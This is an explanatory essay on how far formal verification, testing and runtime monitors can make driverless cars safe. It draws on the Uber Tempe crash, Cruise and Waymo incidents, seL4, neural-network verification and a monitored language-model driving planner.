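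Detecting uncertainty doesn't always help, either. The car in Austin correctly detected uncertainty but received the wrong answer, and the cars in the blackout sent queries about junctions they could have crossed without help.

Stopping can also cause harm. A stationary car in front of an ambulance may delay a patient's care by several minutes, and Streetsblog points out that such delays don't appear in the crash statistics that favour Waymo. In the blackout, stopped cars added to the congestion. But in the school bus incidents and the Cruise crash, the cars moved when they should have stayed still. "Stop when in doubt" is therefore too simple a rule. A better one might be to clear the junction first, then stop at the kerb and let first responders move the car. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments also want Waymo's software to receive their notices to avoid an area, but the company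 wouldn't commit to this at the hearing.

There may still be emergencies in which neither stopping nor asking works. Suppose a driverless taxi is taking a family away from a wildfire when a fallen tree blocks the road and the phone network is down. Improvising a way around the tree could save their lives. Stanford CIS wants emergency plans to allow for lost communications and for large numbers of people who depend on driverless cars, so the possibility is worth taking seriously. None of the eight incidents was of this kind, but a rare emergency could matter a great deal if thousands of cars faced it on the same day.

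For more ordinary problems, designers can choose a default response in advance, but the car still has to judge whether that response is safe. Pulling over was right for Waymo's cars during the blackout, but when Cruise's car pulled over, it dragged a woman along the street because it hadn't detected her.

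## What a proof covers when perception is learned

A proof that Cruise's car always pulls over after a side impact would not have protected the woman it dragged. Like every result in formal verification, such a proof shows that a property holds if certain assumptions are true. For a car, these assumptions describe the sensors, the physics of the vehicle and the behaviour of other road users. If any of them is false, the proof does not establish whether the car is safe.

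Engineers can weaken some assumptions by making the car more cautious. The original RSS rules treat everyone's speed as exactly known. Roohi and colleagues explain that, to allow for inaccurate sensors, a proof has to cover every possible motion close to the measured one. If each speed in the earlier example could be wrong by 1 metre per second, the calculation must use 21 metres per second for the follower and 19 for the leader, which increases the minimum gap from 43 metres to about 52. This works because the error in speed has a known limit. Setting a limit is much harder when the error is software mistaking a person for something else.

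### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber had converted for testing hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

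Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The software tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle or other, alternating | along the next lane or stationary |
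| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that anything classified as "other" would stay still. So although the woman was walking towards the car's path the whole time, the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

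Even the right classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed speed, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber designed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit the woman at 63 km/h.

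### The same inputs with a proved planner

Suppose Uber had used a planner with a proof, like the one for RSS, that it never causes a collision. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, perception would have given this planner a stationary object beside the car's path, or a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane. None of these is a reason to brake, so the car would have continued at full speed.

The object first appeared partly in the car's lane when it was about 28 metres ahead. At 20 metres per second, the RSS formula with the earlier values requires a gap of 68 metres to a stationary object. The RSS proof assumes that the car starts with a safe gap, and an object that appears well inside that gap violates that assumption. The proved planner might have planned a path slightly to the right of the object, as Uber's did at this point, which is safe if the object is stationary.

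A proof could have helped a little just before the impact. A property such as "brake as soon as a collision is predicted" rules out the one-second delay. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and within that limit, braking 1.2 seconds before the impact would have reduced the collision speed only from 63 km/h to about 56. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h, which is much easier to survive. However, verifying the planner against Uber's own specification would not have revealed the delay as an error, because the delay was part of the design.

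Formal methods could have exposed one of the other faults. Discarding an object's history involves no learning, so an engineer could have specified that the software must never treat an object as stationary after observing it in clearly different positions. A model checker that let the classification change at any moment would have found a violation quickly, but only if someone had first thought to specify that property.

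After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

A planner could have avoided the crash without recognising her, by assuming that any unidentified object may move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. If she walked at 1.4 metres per second, she was about 7 metres from the point of impact when lidar first detected an unknown object. Something moving at 2 metres per second covers that distance in 3.5 seconds, and the car was 5.2 seconds away, so the planner would have had to slow down. But it would also have to slow down for every roadside bin or bush it couldn't identify, which would make the ride unpleasant and hold up traffic.

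### From the kernel to the tyres

seL4, the kernel that Bringsjord and Sen favour, is the core of an operating system and controls memory, processor time and communication between programs. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) explains what he and other researchers have proved about it. The main theorem is that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. This rules out kernel crashes and many of the faults that attackers exploit. Further proofs show that the kernel can stop programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. In the original paper, Klein (2009) had to assume that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, was correct, but a separate tool now checks the compiler's output.

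The proofs still assume that the code that starts the kernel and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code are correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they also assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions and has not been tampered with. Two further restrictions matter for driving. The proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, but driving computers normally use many. The version of seL4 for systems that mix urgent and less urgent tasks is not yet verified, although Heiser expects the verification to be finished in 2027.

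The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its electric cars since it launched the ONVO L60 in 2024. In its slides, NIO labels two versions of its in-car operating system as based on the kernel. This shows that a carmaker can put a verified kernel into mass production, but the cars have human drivers, so they provide little evidence about driverless safety.

A verified kernel could prevent a fault in the entertainment system from corrupting the program that controls the brakes. It could also stop other programs on the same computer from altering the moral rules that Bringsjord wants to build into the operating system. But it would have made no difference in Tempe, where Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures. The kernel would still have passed the wrong classification to the planner.

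Extending this kind of proof to the rest of the car would take a lot of work. The first proof of seL4 took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the length of the specification. If a planner needed a specification ten times as long, the proof would take about 1,100 person-years. Dividing the planner into ten independent modules could in theory reduce this to 110, but a planner's parts depend on one another, so the real saving would be smaller.

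Control code, which turns the chosen path into steering and braking, is a better candidate for proof. Its specification can be short, for example that the car stays within 20 centimetres of the path, and engineers understand the physics well. The main assumption is about how well the tyres grip the road. The police in Tempe determined that the SUV could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that dry road, so a proof that assumed at least 7 would have applied. At 7, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The proof doesn't apply on ice that allows only 1.5, where the car needs 133 metres.

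### What tools can prove about a neural network

Most verification tools for neural networks try to prove that small changes in the input do not change the network's classification. For a photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian", the tool tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than, say, 1 per cent. Such proofs are useful because a subtle change to an image can make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit, as Manas and colleagues point out.

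Finding an exact answer is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks with 300 artificial neurons each, from a prototype system for keeping aircraft apart. Later tools have handled some image networks with millions of adjustable numbers, but driving models such as Alpamayo have billions.

Manas and colleagues describe a faster, approximate method called interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates how the ranges combine. Suppose a pixel's brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network copies it into two neurons, subtracts one copy from the other and adds 0.1. The copies cancel, so the result is always 0.1. But the method treats the copies as if they could differ, and calculates a range from −0.1 to 0.3. If the network outputs "pedestrian"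 whenever the result is above zero, its output is always "pedestrian", but the method can't confirm this because the calculated range includes negative numbers. The method never confirms an output that could change within the allowed range, but it also fails to confirm many outputs that stay the same.

Even with better tools, engineers would still have the problem of specifying what to prove. To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, they would need a formula that is true of an image's pixel values exactly when the image contains a pedestrian. Such a formula could itself recognise pedestrians, so the network would hardly be needed. The tools therefore work with labelled photographs and images whose pixel values are very close to theirs. Moving the camera a few centimetres can change many pixels by more than 1 per cent, and the proof then no longer covers the new image.

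The labels also depend on human judgement. The woman in Tempe was on foot, but "bicycle" was a plausible label because she was pushing one. A proof that this classification was stable would have shown only that the system made the mistake consistently.

A network can instead give the planner a set of possible labels. In conformal prediction, another method that Manas and colleagues describe, engineers measure a network's errors on labelled examples, then make the sets large enough to include the right label in, say, 99 per cent of cases. A planner that received "vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian" in Tempe would have had to allow for all three. But the 99 per cent is an average over situations like the examples, so most of the errors could occur in one rare situation, such as people pushing bicycles at night. The sets must also be small, because a set that contains every label is always right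 but useless. One version that also uses knowledge of which labels fit together made the sets up to 80 per cent smaller.

### Checking each decision on the road

Hasuo describes using a verified monitor over a learned planner for RSS. The same arrangement works with other safety checks, such as online verification, which Althoff's group developed. For each moment in the next few seconds, the monitor calculates the reachable set of every other road user, meaning all the places that road user could have reached, given assumed limits on their behaviour. If the car ahead is doing 20 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at up to 12 metres per second squared, then after 1.6 seconds it will have travelled between about 17 and 47 metres. The monitor treats that whole stretch as occupied. It then calculates where the self-driving car could be at each moment without entering an occupied area.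 If at any moment the car has no such place to be, the monitor rejects the planner's proposal.

The reachable sets grow quickly and can soon cover the whole road, so the monitor checks only a short way ahead and always keeps a fail-safe plan ready, such as braking to a standstill. It accepts a new proposal only if the car will still have a fail-safe plan afterwards. Otherwise the car carries out the fail-safe plan it already has. If the car starts with such a plan and other road users stay within the assumed limits, the car will always have one.

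*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses this method to check a language model's suggestions. The software describes the traffic to the model in words, and the model returns three pairs of actions, ranked from best to worst. Each pair combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, go left or go right). The software translates each pair into temporal logic. "Accelerate", for example, becomes G (*a* > 0.2), where *a* is the car's acceleration in metres per second squared. The researchers can also add German traffic rules about safe distances, unnecessary braking and speed limits. The car carries out the first pair that passes the check, or the fail-safe plan if none does.

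In one example, a car was approaching traffic lights at 28 km/h and the user had asked it to "drive faster". The language model, GPT-4o, first suggested accelerating into the right lane. The check rejected this because, after 2.4 seconds, every position the car could reach overlapped with the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. It also rejected the second suggestion but accepted the third, to slow down and stay in lane. When the researchers added the traffic rules, the third suggestion failed too, and the car had to stop.

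The researchers also compared their system with DiLu, a language-model driver without formal checks, in a motorway simulator. They ran each version 30 times in each of three kinds of traffic.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Time spent in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | none |
| SanDRA with most likely predictions | 73–83% | about 7% |
| the same, with traffic rules | 97–100% | 25–26% |
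| SanDRA with reachable sets | 100% | 4–8% |
| the same, with traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% |

The two versions without traffic rules show how much safety depends on the assumptions about other cars. When the check assumed that other cars would keep a constant speed, up to 27 per cent of the runs ended in a collision, and in the lightest traffic this version did worse than DiLu. When the check allowed for everything other cars could do within the assumed limits, there were no collisions. The stronger claim of safety rests on the proof, because 90 runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves. Even 90 independent runs could not exclude a collision rate of about 3 per cent, and these reused ten starting situations.

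Adding the traffic rules to the version with reachable sets reduced the distance the car travelled by 16 to 25 per cent. Lin and colleagues explain that most simulations began with the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake hard at first. Even with the rules in the check, the car broke at least one of them in nearly a third of the time steps, most often the rule against unnecessary braking.

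The check took 0.033 seconds on average, but GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 77 metres. A small model that could run in the car took 0.67 seconds. The computer could check all 12 possible pairs in less time than either model needed to suggest three. It can therefore find a safe action without the language model, whose purpose is to choose a sensible one. These experiments don't establish how well the model does that.

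The simulator also gave the check a correct list of the surrounding vehicles. On a real road, a monitor that relies on the same perception as the planner will make the same mistakes. Volvo had fitted Uber's SUV with automatic emergency braking that used its own radar and camera, but Uber's design switched this off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed of impact to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the results are a good reason to give the monitor separate sensors and software.

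### Proving a limit on actions nobody foresaw

Runtime monitors also answer a question that Bringsjord and Sen's argument raised: if nobody can foresee what a creative car will do, what is there to verify? The proof doesn't need to predict the car's actions. It has to show only that

for every action α, if the car carries out α, then α stays within the limit.

This follows because the monitor blocks every other action. The planner can be a theorem prover, a neural network or something that nobody understands. SanDRA is a limited test of this idea because its language model can choose among only 12 pairs of actions. But the same reasoning would apply to a planner that proposed manoeuvres no engineer had imagined.

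The disadvantage is that the monitor will block even a brilliant idea if it breaks the limit. On the icy hill, a monitor that forbade contact with kerbs and snowbanks would have left Bringsjord stranded, while one that required a low speed and an empty street below could have let him descend. A designer who wants to leave room for invention should therefore, where possible, limit speed and set a minimum distance from people instead of listing permitted manoeuvres.

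Even a carefully chosen limit will be wrong in some emergencies. Suppose the family fleeing the wildfire could escape only by driving through a fence and across a field. A monitor that keeps the car on the road would trap them, and its proof would still be correct. The designer could allow the car to leave the road when its passengers are in mortal danger and the field is empty. But then the proof must also assume that the car can recognise mortal danger and tell whether anyone is in the field. If the car mistook barbecue smoke for a wildfire, it might drive through a fence unnecessarily.

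The law sometimes keeps a strict limit even when doing so may lead to harm. Fisher and colleagues noted in 2020 that German law did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, on the grounds that nobody should endanger one person to save another. A monitor that kept a car to the speed limit on the way to hospital would apply the same principle. A human driver could still choose to speed and explain herself to a judge afterwards, but a passenger in the monitored car would not have that choice.

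Whether a limit does more good than harm is a factual question. If a monitor blocks 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 990 would have caused a crash and 10 would have prevented one, the car is much safer with the monitor. A manufacturer could estimate these numbers by simulating what would have happened if each manoeuvre had gone ahead.

### Combining proof, tests and argument

No single method covers the whole car, so manufacturers have to combine different kinds of evidence. The new UN rules require a safety case for this purpose, and engineering standards give more detailed guidance on its contents.

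ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it would not have addressed the main problem in Tempe, where Uber's system worked as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the design or the sensors are not good enough for the situation. Engineers following it classify situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then reduce the known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, and test for unknown ones. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 that Koopman helped to write, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. Manufacturers choose their own methods and justify them.

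Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car does not hit people who cross between crosswalks at night. A proof could show that the monitor brakes in time for any object that might enter the lane, provided that perception reports the object early enough. Track tests could confirm that the brakes are as strong as the proof assumes, and a verified kernel could support the claim that no other program can interfere with the monitor. To check that perception reports people early enough, the manufacturer would need to test the car with a range of pedestrians, such as people in dark clothes and people pushing bicycles. If it ran 3,000 such tests without a miss, it could be 95 per cent confident that the car misses fewer than about one person in 1,000 under similar conditions.

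The evidence for the whole claim is then no stronger than that figure, even if every proof is perfect. A second perception system with the same record could reduce the rate to one in a million, but only if the two fail independently, and heavy rain might make both fail at once.

A safety case also forces the manufacturer to write down its assumptions so that an assessor can challenge them. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times with software that did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing between crosswalks. Beside the place where the woman was hit, the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there. At the NTSB's request, the city later counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in 24 hours, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. An assessor who read Uber's assumption and visited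 the road would have had good reason to reject it.
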